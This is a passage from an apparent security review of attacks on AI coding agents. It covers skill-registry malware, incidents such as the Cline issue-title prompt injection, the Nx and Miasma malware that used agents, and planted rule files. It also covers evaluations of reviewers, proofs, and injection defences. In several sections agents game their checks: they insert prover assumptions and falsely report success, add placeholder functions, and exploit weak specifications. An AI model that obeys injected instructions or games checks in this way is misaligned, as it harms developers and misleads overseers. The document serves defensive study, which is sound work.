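The shares differ almost tenfold, but the studies covered different registries and used different methods, so the table can't show whether malicious skills are becoming more common. Etteib and colleagues, for example, set their detector to raise few alarms. Even the lowest share is thousands of times higher than the rate of attacks among GitHub items, though a developer installs far fewer skills than the number of issues an agent reads.

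Security companies have reported higher figures. According to Zhao and colleagues, Snyk confirmed malicious content in 76 of 3,984 skills (1.9%), and Koi Security reported 341 malicious entries among 2,857 on ClawHub (11.9%). Koi's audit covered a much smaller registry, where one large campaign could greatly raise the percentage.

Automated scanners produce the highest figures, but they often disagree. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) gathered 238,180 skills and compared the scanners that marketplaces use, which flagged between 3.8% and 41.9% of the skills they checked. Five scanners had all examined the same 27,111 skills, of which 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner and only 33 by all five. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that three scanners on ClawHub disagreed about 23,702 of 61,990 skills.

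Most of these alarms are probably false. Holzbauer and colleagues used a language model to compare each skill in 2,887 cases that two scanners had flagged with the software project around it. Only 15 of these flagged cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious. The comparison could miss a malicious skill if an attacker built a convincing project around it. Still, the low share supports the advice in *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of tool servers for agents, to treat a scanner's output as a sign of risk and to publish the scanner's measured precision with any count.

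Removal affects these numbers more than it seems to affect GitHub's. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) notes that platforms and users tend to remove malicious skills once they detect them, so a snapshot misses those already removed. Xiong and Zhang found that the top tenth of skills on ClawHub received 47% of downloads, so a popular malicious skill could reach many developers, while an obscure one might reach nobody.

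Accidental security flaws are also common in skills. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026. Among skills whose dependencies could be identified, 49.6% relied on a version with a known vulnerability. An agent's input could reach the vulnerable function in only 3.0% of the affected skills, so an attacker could use few of these vulnerabilities. More seriously, 315 skills (0.65%) had a flaw in their own code that let hostile input run commands. That is not far below the share of ClawHub skills that Zhao and colleagues confirmed as malicious. An attacker who finds one of these flaws can exploit it without publishing a skill, by getting the right text in front of an agent that uses the flawed one.

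## Incidents and disclosed vulnerabilities

The best evidence on harm is a small number of incidents that companies and security firms have described in detail, because counts of hostile text on public platforms don't show whether any of it did harm. Of the eight cases below, from July 2025 to October 2026, six seem to be the work of attackers and two are researchers' demonstrations. Most accounts come from the company whose product was at fault or from firms that sell protection, so few are neutral about how serious a case was.

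### Tampered copies of coding tools

Attackers can reach a coding agent's users by altering the agent's software before users download it. On 13 July 2025, someone added malicious code to the public source of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding extension for the editor Visual Studio Code. According to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* (2025), the code included a prompt and was meant to wipe data, and the extension had nearly one million installs. *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a notice from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, attributes the incident to an access token with overly broad permissions.

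Amazon's release process then included the malicious code in version 1.84.0, which went out to users. A syntax error in the attacker's code stopped it from running, and AWS concluded that it had changed nothing on customers' systems.

Outside security researchers reported the change. In its first notice, on 23 July, AWS described an attempted "potentially unapproved code modification". AWS confirmed that users had received the code only when it updated the notice two days later.

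On 29 October 2026, the extension marketplace run by Cursor, the company behind an AI code editor, served an attacker's malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, estimates that at most 5,000 users may have downloaded a copy, which does not mean that all their machines were infected. Anthropic had not published these copies, and Cursor found no fault in Anthropic's product.

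The break-in began with an access key that leaked from Fireworks, a company that trained and ran models for Cursor. The key gave access to records of coding agents' past sessions. A few of those records contained credentials, which the attacker used to reach some of Cursor's internal tools. Data from those tools included another credential, which let the attacker place files directly in the marketplace's storage.

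The malicious extension tried to set up lasting remote access to each computer. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the attacker could not have logged in to most machines, because the code contained errors and lacked administrator rights. The extension still sent details of the computer to the attacker and left scripts that kept running after the user removed it. Cursor's monitoring had detected the wider break-in, and the company removed the extension and had the attacker's server taken offline.

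### A release that probably began with an issue title

The attackers in those two cases reached users through misplaced or overly permissive credentials. In the attack on Cline, another coding agent, the attacker probably obtained the credential by prompt injection.

On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen token to publish a new version of Cline's command-line tool on npm. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), it was identical to the previous release except for a script that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later.

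*A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads in that time. The number of machines affected was probably lower, because automated systems also download packages, sometimes repeatedly. Cline says that the release delivered no malicious code. But people who installed it also got a second agent they had not asked for, with broad access to their computers, and the attacker could have chosen to install something worse.

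Cline used an AI agent to sort new GitHub issues, and anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it by opening one. The security researcher Adnan Khan discovered that instructions in an issue's title could take control of the agent. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) reports that he published the flaw on 9 February, after getting no response from Cline, and traces the attacker's first access to a specific issue with an injected title.

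SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* is more cautious, noting that nobody had publicly confirmed exactly how the attacker stole the token. Khan's own test doesn't explain the theft, because he worked on a mirror of the project, according to his statement in the AI Incident Database. Prompt injection is therefore the likely but not certain cause. Cline's advisory credits Khan as a reporter of the incident.

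If this account is right, an issue title served as a poisoned document that misled Cline's own agent, and the resulting release was a poisoned dependency for Cline's users. A maintainer who lets an agent read issues filed by strangers can therefore expose users who never read those issues.

### Malware that uses the agents it finds

Attackers have also used coding agents that were already on their victims' computers. Nx is a build system that helps developers compile and test large projects. It had 4.6 million downloads a week, according to *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025). On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx on npm.

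The malware collected passwords, access tokens and cryptocurrency wallets, and posted what it found in public GitHub repositories under the victims' accounts. It also ran command-line AI tools, including Claude and Gemini, to help with the search. *s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025) calls this the first documented case of malware using such tools to find and steal data.

The malicious versions of the Nx package were available for just over five hours. The security company Wiz found more than 1,000 valid GitHub tokens and about 20,000 leaked files, according to BeyondMachines' *Supply chain attack uses AI tools to compromise Nx developer package*. Two days later, attackers used the stolen tokens to make some victims' private repositories public, according to Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*. A scanner at the security company Socket flagged the malware.

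As with Cline, the attackers began with a specially written title, but this one was on a pull request and exploited a conventional flaw in an automated build workflow. The flaw was five days old, and exploiting it did not require misleading a language model. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings From Recent Npm Supply Chain Compromises* (2025) confirms that the flaw gave the attackers a token for publishing packages. The attackers used the AI tools only once the malware was running with the developer's permissions. The tools may have made the search more thorough, but the attackers could have stolen much of the same material without them.

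The Miasma worm of June 2026, self-spreading malware that stole developers' secrets, used coding agents as one way to start running. On 3 June, it published 57 malicious packages on npm and also went directly into source repositories on GitHub. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) describes one change there that was labelled as a dependency update but added no dependencies. The change set the malware to start through five developer tools, including Claude Code, so a developer could trigger it by opening the project, without installing a package.

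Dataminr's list of the planted files includes settings for Claude Code and Gemini and a rule file for Cursor. Published code that appears to be Miasma's covers 15 tools. A harness can run a command in its settings without any decision by the model. A rule file is text for the model to follow, so Miasma probably relied on prompt injection in Cursor but not in Claude Code.

GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories on 5 June after the worm reached them, according to Hyrax's *Miasma* (2026). ThaiCERT's *Miasma Malware Campaign Found Hiding Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Microsoft detected another wave later that month, in which attackers took over one maintainer's npm account and published more than 20 malicious package versions in under three seconds. The attack had victims, but these counts of packages and repositories don't show how many developers lost secrets.

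### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

The clearest case of text aimed at a developer's own agent comes from Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents. *Markdown Is the New Executable*, which it published on 22 October 2026, describes a rule file planted on a customer's computer. Someone had started a coding agent in the Downloads folder. The agent loaded the file from there and tried to install an npm package already known to be malicious. Forever's software blocked the installation before the package's code ran, and there was no known damage.

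According to *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026), the file was 13 kilobytes long and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, with the installation step near the end. Forever could not find out how the file reached the computer. The company showed that a web page can save such a file without the user's agreement, but not that one did so here. It is also unclear whether the file's author was a criminal or a careless tester.

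In Forever's own tests, Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts, and similar files also worked on Claude Code. This fits the earlier experiments, in which rule files worked better when they specified one concrete step than when they contained general advice.

About half of Forever's customers start coding agents in the Downloads folder, and the company counted more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions started there. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) cautions that these figures all come from Forever, whose article is also advertising. Customers who pay for agent monitoring may also use agents more than other companies do.

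### What researchers demonstrated

The next two cases are researchers' demonstrations, with no reported victims. On 25 June 2026, Mozilla's security group 0DIN showed that Claude Code could give an attacker control of a developer's computer when asked to get a newly downloaded project running. The agent read the setup notes, hit an error and applied the documented fix, which fetched a harmful instruction from outside the project.

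0DIN's *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* argues that no scanner or human reviewer would notice the attack, because the harmful text is never in the project. That seems too strong, since something in the project has to fetch the text and run it, and a careful reviewer might question that step. But a reviewer who looks only for malicious code would probably miss the attack.

Cybersecurity News' *New Claude Code Attack Allows Attackers to Take Full Control* (2026) calls the demonstration indirect prompt injection, although the agent was following setup notes to do what its user had asked, and a person following the same notes would presumably have had the same result. The demonstration resembles Rehberger's archive attack, which Willison stopped calling prompt injection after a reader objected. The number of prompt injections counted depends partly on which definition is used.

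Three researchers at AIR Security disclosed Plugin4Shell on 17 September 2026. The vulnerability concerned plugins, which are add-on tools that coding agents install from a marketplace. A marketplace can pin a plugin to the exact version that someone reviewed. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) explains that the agents requested the pinned version but never verified that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore substitute malicious code without using any misleading text. If automatic updates were on, the user would not have to click anything.

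The flaw affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* refers to millions of affected agents, meaning agents that had the flaw rather than agents that were attacked. According to Sakis (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed their products by 21 September, but Copilot had no fix and Gemini CLI would not get one because Google had discontinued it. An attacker would first need control of a plugin that people had installed, so most users were at much less risk than the number of vulnerable agents suggests. But the flaw defeated a precaution that careful users and marketplaces relied on.

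Vendors have disclosed similar but less dramatic flaws. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledges that some commands could run without approval after a user opened a chat and the agent accessed a malicious file. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) says that commands in a project's configuration files could run automatically after a user chose to trust the project. Both flaws required some user action, and AWS presents them as vulnerabilities, not as attacks on customers.

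### Prompt injection and ordinary compromise

The table lists the cases by date. Extensions, plugins and command-line tools count as dependencies here because developers install them much as they install packages.

| Case | Status | Entry point | Role of prompt injection | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q extension, July 2025 | Attack that failed | Dependency | A prompt in the malicious code, not the way in | Wipe data |
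| Nx packages, August 2025 | Attack with victims | Dependency | None; malware prompted local AI tools directly | Steal secrets |
| Cline release, February 2026 | Attack with victims | Document, then dependency | Probably the way in | Install another agent |
| Miasma worm, June 2026 | Attack with victims | Dependencies and project files | Probably one of several ways to start the malware | Steal secrets and spread |
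| 0DIN project, June 2026 | Demonstration | Document | Depends on the definition | Control the computer |
| Plugin4Shell, September 2026 | Demonstration | Dependency | None | Run malicious code |
| Instruction file for Codex, October 2026 | Attempted attack, blocked | Document | The way in | Install a malicious package |
| Claude Code extension, October 2026 | Attack with victims | Dependency | None | Control the computer |

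Five of the six real cases involved tampered packages, extensions or source repositories. Prompt injection was the entry point for the sixth, the instruction file, and probably for Cline. It probably also helped start Miasma in Cursor. The two categories overlap because Cline's attacker seems to have used prompt injection to carry out an ordinary package compromise.

Credentials were a more common weakness than models' susceptibility to injected instructions. Attackers used a stolen token or one with excessive permissions, or took over an account, at some stage of the attacks on Amazon Q, Nx, Cline and Cursor's marketplace, and in Miasma's late-June wave. A model that resisted every injected instruction would have made no difference in the case of the tampered Claude Code extension, and little difference to the theft of the Nx publishing token. These cases are among the best documented and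 are not a random sample, so their proportions are weak evidence about attacks in general.

In some of the six cases, an agent took the harmful action or would have taken it. The AI tools on Nx victims' computers searched for secrets, and Cline's sorting agent probably helped to expose a publishing token. Amazon Q would have deleted data if the attacker's code had run, and the agent in the Downloads folder tried to install malware. The extension in Cursor's marketplace was conventional malware that did not need an agent.

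### Why none of these is a steered program

None of the eight cases appears to have produced a program steered by an attacker. The nearest is the worm Mini Shai-Hulud, which Tenable found rewriting the files that set what AI coding assistants do whenever a developer opens a project. An attacker could use such files to influence the code an agent writes, but Tenable describes them as a way to stay on the machine after stealing tokens and other credentials. The GitHub census found one attempt to add a hidden function to a game, and the Context Hub experiment showed that agents will add an attacker's package to a project, but neither is a confirmed case in production.

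Steered programs may really be rare. An attacker who can run code on a developer's computer can steal passwords within minutes, but a planted flaw is useful only if the developer keeps the code, someone deploys it and the attacker can then reach the running program. Ordinary software also contains many accidental flaws, so an attacker can often look for one instead of planting one. Judging by the cases above, criminals who want money quickly seem to have easier methods.

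Steered programs may also exist without anyone recognising them. The malware in these cases acted conspicuously, for example by creating public repositories, installing an unexpected program or contacting an outside server. Defenders took down the Nx, Cline and Claude Code releases within five to eleven hours. The malicious code in Amazon Q did nothing visible because it could not run, and AWS's first public notice came ten days after the change. One case is weak evidence, and companies may find a problem some time before they announce it. Still, a dormant flaw in a working program could plausibly last far longer.

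Attribution is harder still. A developer who notices that a download function lacks a certificate check would naturally add the check and treat the omission as a mistake. To confirm that someone had steered the agent, an investigator would have to find out what the agent had read, show that this material caused the flaw and establish that someone had planted it on purpose. A web page the agent read may have changed since then, and the project's history will probably name the developer who accepted the code.

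A simple calculation shows how much the lack of confirmed cases can tell us. Suppose $N$ steered programs are in use and each independently has a probability $d$ that someone identifies it and publishes the finding. The chance of no confirmed case is

$$(1-d)^N$$

If $d$ were 10%, the chance that 100 steered programs would all go unrecognized would be about 1 in 38,000. If $d$ were 1%, the chance would be 37%. Nobody has measured $d$, and a patient adversary, such as an intelligence service, would try to keep it low. The absence of confirmed cases is therefore decent evidence against a large number of careless attempts, but little evidence against a small number of careful ones.

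Better records of what agents read would make such flaws easier to trace. The records would also need protection, since the attack on Cursor's marketplace began with credentials in stored records of agents' sessions.

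## Evaluations of tests, reviewers and proofs

Developers may never learn what an agent read, but they can still check the code it wrote. The usual checks are tests, human review, automated review and, for a small share of software, formal proof. Researchers have evaluated all four, though mostly on accidental flaws.

### What a passing test suite shows

A project from 2026 shows how much code these checks now have to cover. Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript, was written in about 535,000 lines of the language Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving it to Rust in 11 days as the only engineer, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. The change added just over a million lines. Someone reading 500 lines an hour would need about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work, to read them once.

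Sumner, who works at Anthropic, read a lot of the code but relied mainly on tests and AI reviewers. Bun's existing test suite makes more than a million comparisons, and two AI reviewers examined every line. Sumner merged the new code only when the whole suite passed on every platform, with no tests skipped or deleted.

The rewrite still introduced 19 known regressions, faults in things that had worked before. One involved an assertion, a statement that programmers add to catch mistakes. Zig runs the code inside an assertion in every version of a program, but the Rust equivalent is left out of the version released to users. The assertion contained a step that Bun needed, so the code worked in the developers' version but failed in the released one.

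Nineteen regressions in a million lines is a good result for ordinary reliability. It gives less assurance about security, because a security flaw may never break anything that users would notice. After the merge, Bun's team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and acted on the findings. It also began continuously feeding generated inputs to Bun's parsers, which led to about 15 more fixes. The original test suite had passed despite these problems.

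### Developers with a poisoned assistant

Direct evidence on how well people catch steered code comes from coding assistants that predate agents. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023) gave three short programming tasks to 30 professional developers, in three groups of ten that each included four security specialists. One group had an assistant that wrote whole snippets on request, one had an assistant that completed code as they typed, and one had no assistant. The researchers had poisoned the model behind both assistants so that it suggested insecure code for these tasks.

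The table shows the share of developers whose code had each flaw. The figures in brackets show the share who introduced the flaw by accepting a poisoned suggestion.

| Group | Fixed encryption key | Weak encryption mode | SQL injection | Injected system commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets on request | 100% (90%) | 80% (80%) | 90% (90%) | 70% (70%) |
| Code completion | 80% (40%) | 30% (30%) | 80% (30%) | 50% (30%) |
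| No assistant | 44% | 11% | 90% | 20% |

Every developer who could request snippets accepted poisoned code at least once, including all four security specialists. In the completion group, one specialist had already chosen a safe encryption mode but accepted the assistant's weak one while fixing an unrelated error.

Functional tests revealed almost none of the flaws. Of the 90 programs, 89 worked correctly, and 62 of those had at least one of the flaws in the table.

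The study doesn't isolate the effect of the poison, because no group had a clean assistant. Nine of the ten developers with no assistant also wrote code open to SQL injection, so the poison can't have made much difference on that task. The developers were writing small programs in a laboratory, not reviewing code that customers would use. Today's agents hand over much larger changes, and these results can't show how carefully developers read them.

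### AI reviewers and code scanners

AI reviewers can read all of a large change, but they differ greatly in how many security flaws they find. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SecPRBench, a benchmark of 265 real changes that left security flaws in nine major projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Each reviewer received the change, its description and the project's code, with no hint about the flaw. A reviewer got credit only if it explained the flaw's cause correctly. The eight models tested found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws.

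The reviewers tended to miss the same flaws. The best four each missed about a quarter. If their misses had been independent, those four together would have missed only about one flaw in the whole set:

$$0.25^4 \times 265 \approx 1$$

All eight models missed the same 23. Adding reviewers therefore helps less than one would expect from their individual scores, even when the reviewers come from different companies and nobody has poisoned anything.

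In 68% of the misses, the reviewer flagged a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. A careful developer might still find the real flaw there, but one who fixed only the reported problem would leave it in place.

False alarms are harder to measure. Yang and colleagues also made a repaired version of each change, and reviewers often wrote nearly identical findings about both versions. A specific, plausible warning can therefore describe a flaw that has been fixed. The researchers do not count a reviewer's other findings as false alarms, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in each change.

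Tools sold or published for security review were not reliably better. OpenAI's Codex Security had a detection rate 8.3 percentage points lower than the same model in ordinary Codex, mostly because it often reported nothing. A security harness from Anthropic had a rate 7.7 points higher on the tasks it completed, but cost more.

SecPRBench contains only flaws that developers introduced by accident. *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that three AI reviewers caught 85% to 91% of 1,088 planted flaws, but the researchers did not measure how often the reviewers rejected harmless changes. They counted a flaw as caught if the attack no longer worked on the code left after review, and did not check whether that code still did its job. A reviewer could score well by removing features along with the flaw, so a catch rate on its own can't show whether a reviewer is useful.

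A test of self-review in *Broken by Default* (2026) doesn't measure false alarms either, because it included only vulnerable code. The researchers gave models 89 pieces of code that the same models had written and that a mathematical solver had proved vulnerable. The models recognised 70 of them as vulnerable (78.7%), but a model that objected to everything would have scored 100%.

*CR-Bench-v2* (2026) has a better design. It tests reviewers on 584 changes with known bugs and measures both the share of those bugs they find and the share of their comments that a developer could act on. The second figure matters because developers soon ignore a tool that is usually wrong.

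Conventional scanners apply fixed rules, so persuasive text in the project can't stop them from issuing a warning. They detected the flaws in several of the poisoning experiments, but they find only patterns that someone has described, and they missed CodeBreaker's disguised code. They also raise false alarms and work poorly on large projects.

A clean result from any of these tools can also become outdated. Livshits points out that code that withstands today's models may not withstand next year's, and that attackers may have private models better than the defenders'. Defenders can rerun their checks with newer models too, but someone has to keep checking code that already seems finished.

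### What a proof adds

Tests cover a sample of inputs, whereas a formal proof can cover all of them. A proof needs a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do. For a program $p$, a simple specification has the form

$$\forall x:\ \mathrm{Pre}(x) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Post}(x, p(x))$$

Here $\mathrm{Pre}$ describes the inputs the program must handle, and $\mathrm{Post}$ describes what must be true of the result. For the download function, the specification might require that the report ends up in the reports folder, whatever file name the server sends. A program called a prover then checks a mathematical argument that the function always meets this requirement.

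The version with the unchecked file name would fail even if it misbehaved on only one name in $2^{64}$, whether a tired colleague or a poisoned model had written it. This is the appeal of secure program synthesis, in which a system automatically produces a program, a security specification and a proof that the program meets the specification.

Proofs used to take specialists months or years, but coding agents have greatly reduced the work. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had agents write and verify security software in SPARK, a language designed for proof. The agents ran first on GPT-5.5 and later on Claude Opus 4.8. The software included encryption routines, a secure messaging client and parts of the protocols that protect internet connections. The prover verified all 49,280 proof obligations, the claims that must hold for the proof to succeed. About 5,000 of these concerned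 one component that people had written.

For one encryption scheme, FrodoKEM, Philipp compares about six hours of supervising agents with six weeks of work by a junior developer. Using agents therefore reduced human time by a factor of roughly 20 to 40, depending on what the comparison includes, but this estimate comes from a single case.

The number of obligations measures how much the prover checked, not how strong the guarantees are. For a few components, such as the hash functions and the AES encryption routines, the proofs show that the code computes the right result. For every communication protocol and every scheme designed to resist quantum computers, they show only that the code will not fail in certain ways, such as reading outside its memory, so it could still compute the wrong answer.

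### Errors that the proofs did not reveal

Philipp found defects in code that had passed all its required proofs. FrodoKEM comes in several sizes, and the agent wrote an encoding step that was correct only for the smallest. The code still passed its proofs and matched the published test values for that size. Testing it against the values for the larger sizes exposed the error.

In SSH, a protocol for logging in to other computers, the agent swapped two fields in the formula for deriving encryption keys. Every proof succeeded again, because no specification described that formula. The opening exchange with another computer also worked, and the error appeared only when the program sent its first encrypted message to OpenSSH, an independent implementation, which could not read it.

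A proof that an encryption routine returns the right answer doesn't cover how long the routine takes. If it takes slightly longer for some keys than for others, an observer may be able to work out the key, so Philipp added separate timing tests.

Checks other than proof caught the FrodoKEM and SSH errors because both caused failures that an independent test could observe. An adversary would have no reason to plant a flaw that stopped the program from communicating. Philipp's combination of proofs, test values and independent software therefore provides good evidence about accidental errors, but weaker evidence about planted errors that would pass all of those checks.

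Code verified by specialists has similar gaps. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in two formally verified cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in parts that the proofs did not cover, and one of those caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in verified code from Amazon, but says the two projects differed in how clearly they documented what their proofs covered.

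Proof is still useful despite these cases. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* discusses HACL*, an older library that generates 135,000 lines of code from verified source. Its makers acknowledge several bugs in nine years of use, which seems few for so much cryptographic code. But users need to know which properties were proved and for which parts of the program, and the label "formally verified" doesn't specify either.

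### Satisfying the check without doing the job

An agent that keeps working until a check passes may find it easier to weaken the check than to fix the program. When one of Philipp's agents could not prove some proof obligations, it inserted statements telling the prover to assume they were true, then reported success. A human reviewer noticed. After Philipp banned the practice in the agent's instructions, the agent began excluding code from the proof. An automatic ban on exclusions would not have worked, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to be excluded.

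Something similar happened with Bun, where Sumner told the agents to get the code to compile and they put placeholders in place of functions that would not compile. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds, until Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. Neither project involved an adversary, but the agents could sometimes reach their goal with less work by doing it the wrong way.

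Training can reinforce such shortcuts. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a small model to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. A program earned the full reward if Dafny verified it and a partial reward if it only compiled. On 265 tasks kept out of training, the average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1% of the maximum. These averages include partial rewards, so they are not the shares of programs that passed verification.

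Much of this improvement may not have come from better programming. Tan examined the model's answers to five of the tasks and found it exploiting weak specifications. One task described a packing problem, but its specification required only that the answer not be negative, so the model wrote code that always returned zero. Another specification included a helper function that calculated the answer, and the model's code called that function. Tan had blocked attempts to alter the specification or switch off verification, but these answers needed neither because they met the specification as written.

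Five tasks are too few to show how much of the gain came from shortcuts. Tan used Claude Opus 4.5 to screen a wider set of 2,334 Dafny tasks for weak, revealing or trivial specifications, and kept 1,149. In a new training run on the filtered tasks, the average reward on held-out tasks peaked at 24.7% and ended at 9.7%. The lower scores are consistent with the loss of easy shortcuts, but the filter also removed the easiest tasks, so the drop doesn't measure cheating alone. Tan later used a larger model that could read the verifier's error messages and try again. The share of programs that passed verification then rose from 9.7% to 31.1%, so training against a verifier can produce real progress when the specifications are better.

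The weak specifications in Tan's first dataset were accidental. An adversary who could weaken a specification deliberately would benefit from the same process. In Roesner and Kohno's experiments, poisoned benchmarks similarly rewarded agents for skipping certificate checks.

### The case for proof, and whether provers can resist attack

In *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program*, Max von Hippel, Quinn Dougherty and colleagues argue for much wider use of proof on AI-written code, despite these problems. A proof's validity doesn't depend on which model wrote the program, so people could use code from a model they don't trust. Asking another language model to judge the code gives only statistical assurance, and that model might have a backdoor of its own. Models can now write many proofs cheaply, so the expense that once confined proof to a few critical systems matters less.

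The argument applies especially well to poisoned documents. A prover's result doesn't depend on manuals or comments, so an attacker can't change it by planting a plausible page. An AI reviewer that loads the project's rule file could be misled by instructions planted in that file.

One serious weakness, according to the same essay, is that a program can satisfy every property in its specification and still be dangerous in a way nobody thought to include. Another is that writing specifications is very hard even for experts, and the essay treats better tools for it as a condition for most of the other work. The difficulty is probably greatest for everyday software. Cryptographers can state exactly what an encryption routine should return, but it is much less clear what would make a note-taking app secure when it depends on a database, a payment company and several other outside services.

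Provers are another weakness, because their designers mostly expected honest users who make mistakes. In ordinary logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so if a bug in a prover lets someone prove one false statement, that person can "prove" any program correct. Some provers also let users declare code trustworthy without proof, and Lean, a popular prover, can run code while it processes a file. The essay's list of possible attacks includes inconsistent assumptions, errors in the prover's own code and tampering with the software it depends on. Its author and Dougherty have begun testing Lean with generated inputs to look for proofs of false statements.

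Other supporters of proof reply that developers can repair these weaknesses. Lean checks proofs with a relatively small core program, the kernel, and many of the obvious weaknesses are in the convenience features around it. Lean's documentation now describes a tool called comparator for checking proofs from untrusted sources. It checks that the submitted proof is of the statement the user supplied and that the kernel accepts it. A proof should fail this check if the agent proved an easier statement or added a convenient assumption.

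This reply seems largely right about provers, because one small program that thousands of people use is easier to defend than every program an agent writes. But a stronger prover can't correct a specification. A commenter on the essay distinguishes whether the program follows from the specification, which a machine can check, from whether the specification captures what people need, which no proof can settle by itself. The essay's author agreed.

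### When the specification is poisoned

Agents increasingly write the specifications as well as the programs, which gives an adversary another way to influence the result. In Philipp's project, agents wrote most of the specifications and a person reviewed them.

Suppose an agent is building the download function and reads a poisoned manual, which falsely claims that the server's certificate needs no checking. The agent drafts a specification that covers file names and folders but omits certificates. It then writes a function that skips the certificate check and proves that the function meets the specification. The proof is valid, but the attacker's flaw passes verification because the specification doesn't require the check. A poisoned research paper could have the same effect by leaving one condition out of a definition.

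The experiments on poisoned documents measured the code agents wrote or the actions they took, so they don't show how often specifications are poisoned. The risk remains because the specification comes from the same context as the code. Tests that the agent writes can be unreliable for the same reason. Philipp warns that an agent writing both the code and its tests can make the same wrong assumption in both, so the tests pass.

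The obvious protection is for a person to write the specification or check it against sources the agent did not choose. A specification is often much shorter than the program, so this can take far less time than reviewing the code. But whoever checks it has to notice missing requirements, which is harder than judging the ones already written.

Livshits doubts that developers will do this reliably. Many already accept an agent's changes by default, and with proof tools they would repeatedly have to approve specifications and settle ambiguous cases. Astrogator, one system he discusses, is meant to make the task easier by stating the user's intention in a formal language close to ordinary English. In a test on 1,260 programs, it identified 92% of the incorrect ones and verified 83% of the correct ones, so users would still have to deal with the remaining 17% of correct programs.

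Livshits would prefer to enforce fixed security rules while the model writes code, such as requiring a bounds check whenever a program reads from a list. These rules are also a specification, and someone could write them badly. But a security team can write them once for many programs, before any agent opens the documents for a particular job.

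## Evaluations of defences on what the agent reads and may do

Checks on finished code come too late to stop an agent from leaking a password while it works. Other defences act earlier, while the agent is reading, deciding and installing. These are mostly designed to stop attackers from hijacking the agent's actions, and most tests measure that, so their effect on attacks that steer the code it writes usually has to be inferred.

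### Training models to resist injection

AI companies train their models to ignore injected instructions. Broadly, they set tasks in which some tool output contains a planted command, and reward the model for carrying on with the user's request. How well this works depends heavily on the attacker.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, includes three relevant tests. The easiest uses a fixed collection of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, which cover coding, using other tools and operating a computer through its screen. Gray Swan, an AI security company, took the attacks from public competitions and kept those that worked on many models. For the other two tests, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each one. The stronger version of this attacker trained for longer and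 on more varied attacks.

The table gives the chance that at least one of 15 fixed attacks succeeds, and the share of the trained attackers' attempts that succeeded. Probes are an extra filter.

| Model | Fixed attacks, 15 tries | Older trained attacker | Stronger trained attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
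| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |

Even the ranking of the models depends on the attacker. Opus 5 did much better than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker but much worse against the stronger one, so a buyer who saw only one of these columns could easily pick the wrong model.

A safeguard against misuse apparently made injection easier in the tests of Fable 5.1. The safeguard is a separate classifier that looks for risky cybersecurity requests and hands them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the coding tests, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of requests from the older attacker and about 64% from the stronger one. Without probes, every successful attack in both tests occurred when Opus 4.8 was answering. The handover made no visible difference on the fixed attacks, so that test alone would not have revealed the problem. Fable 5.1 resisted every attack in the requests it answered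 itself, but the classifier had let those requests through, so they may have contained milder attacks.

Anthropic describes the trained attacker as a deliberately generous assumption, because real attackers don't know the exact deployment and risk being detected if they keep trying. That is fair for an attack on one company's private set-up, but less reassuring for a popular coding agent, since anyone can install the same product and practise attacks on their own copy. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor to the tested model on 9 November, so the figures describe the previous version.

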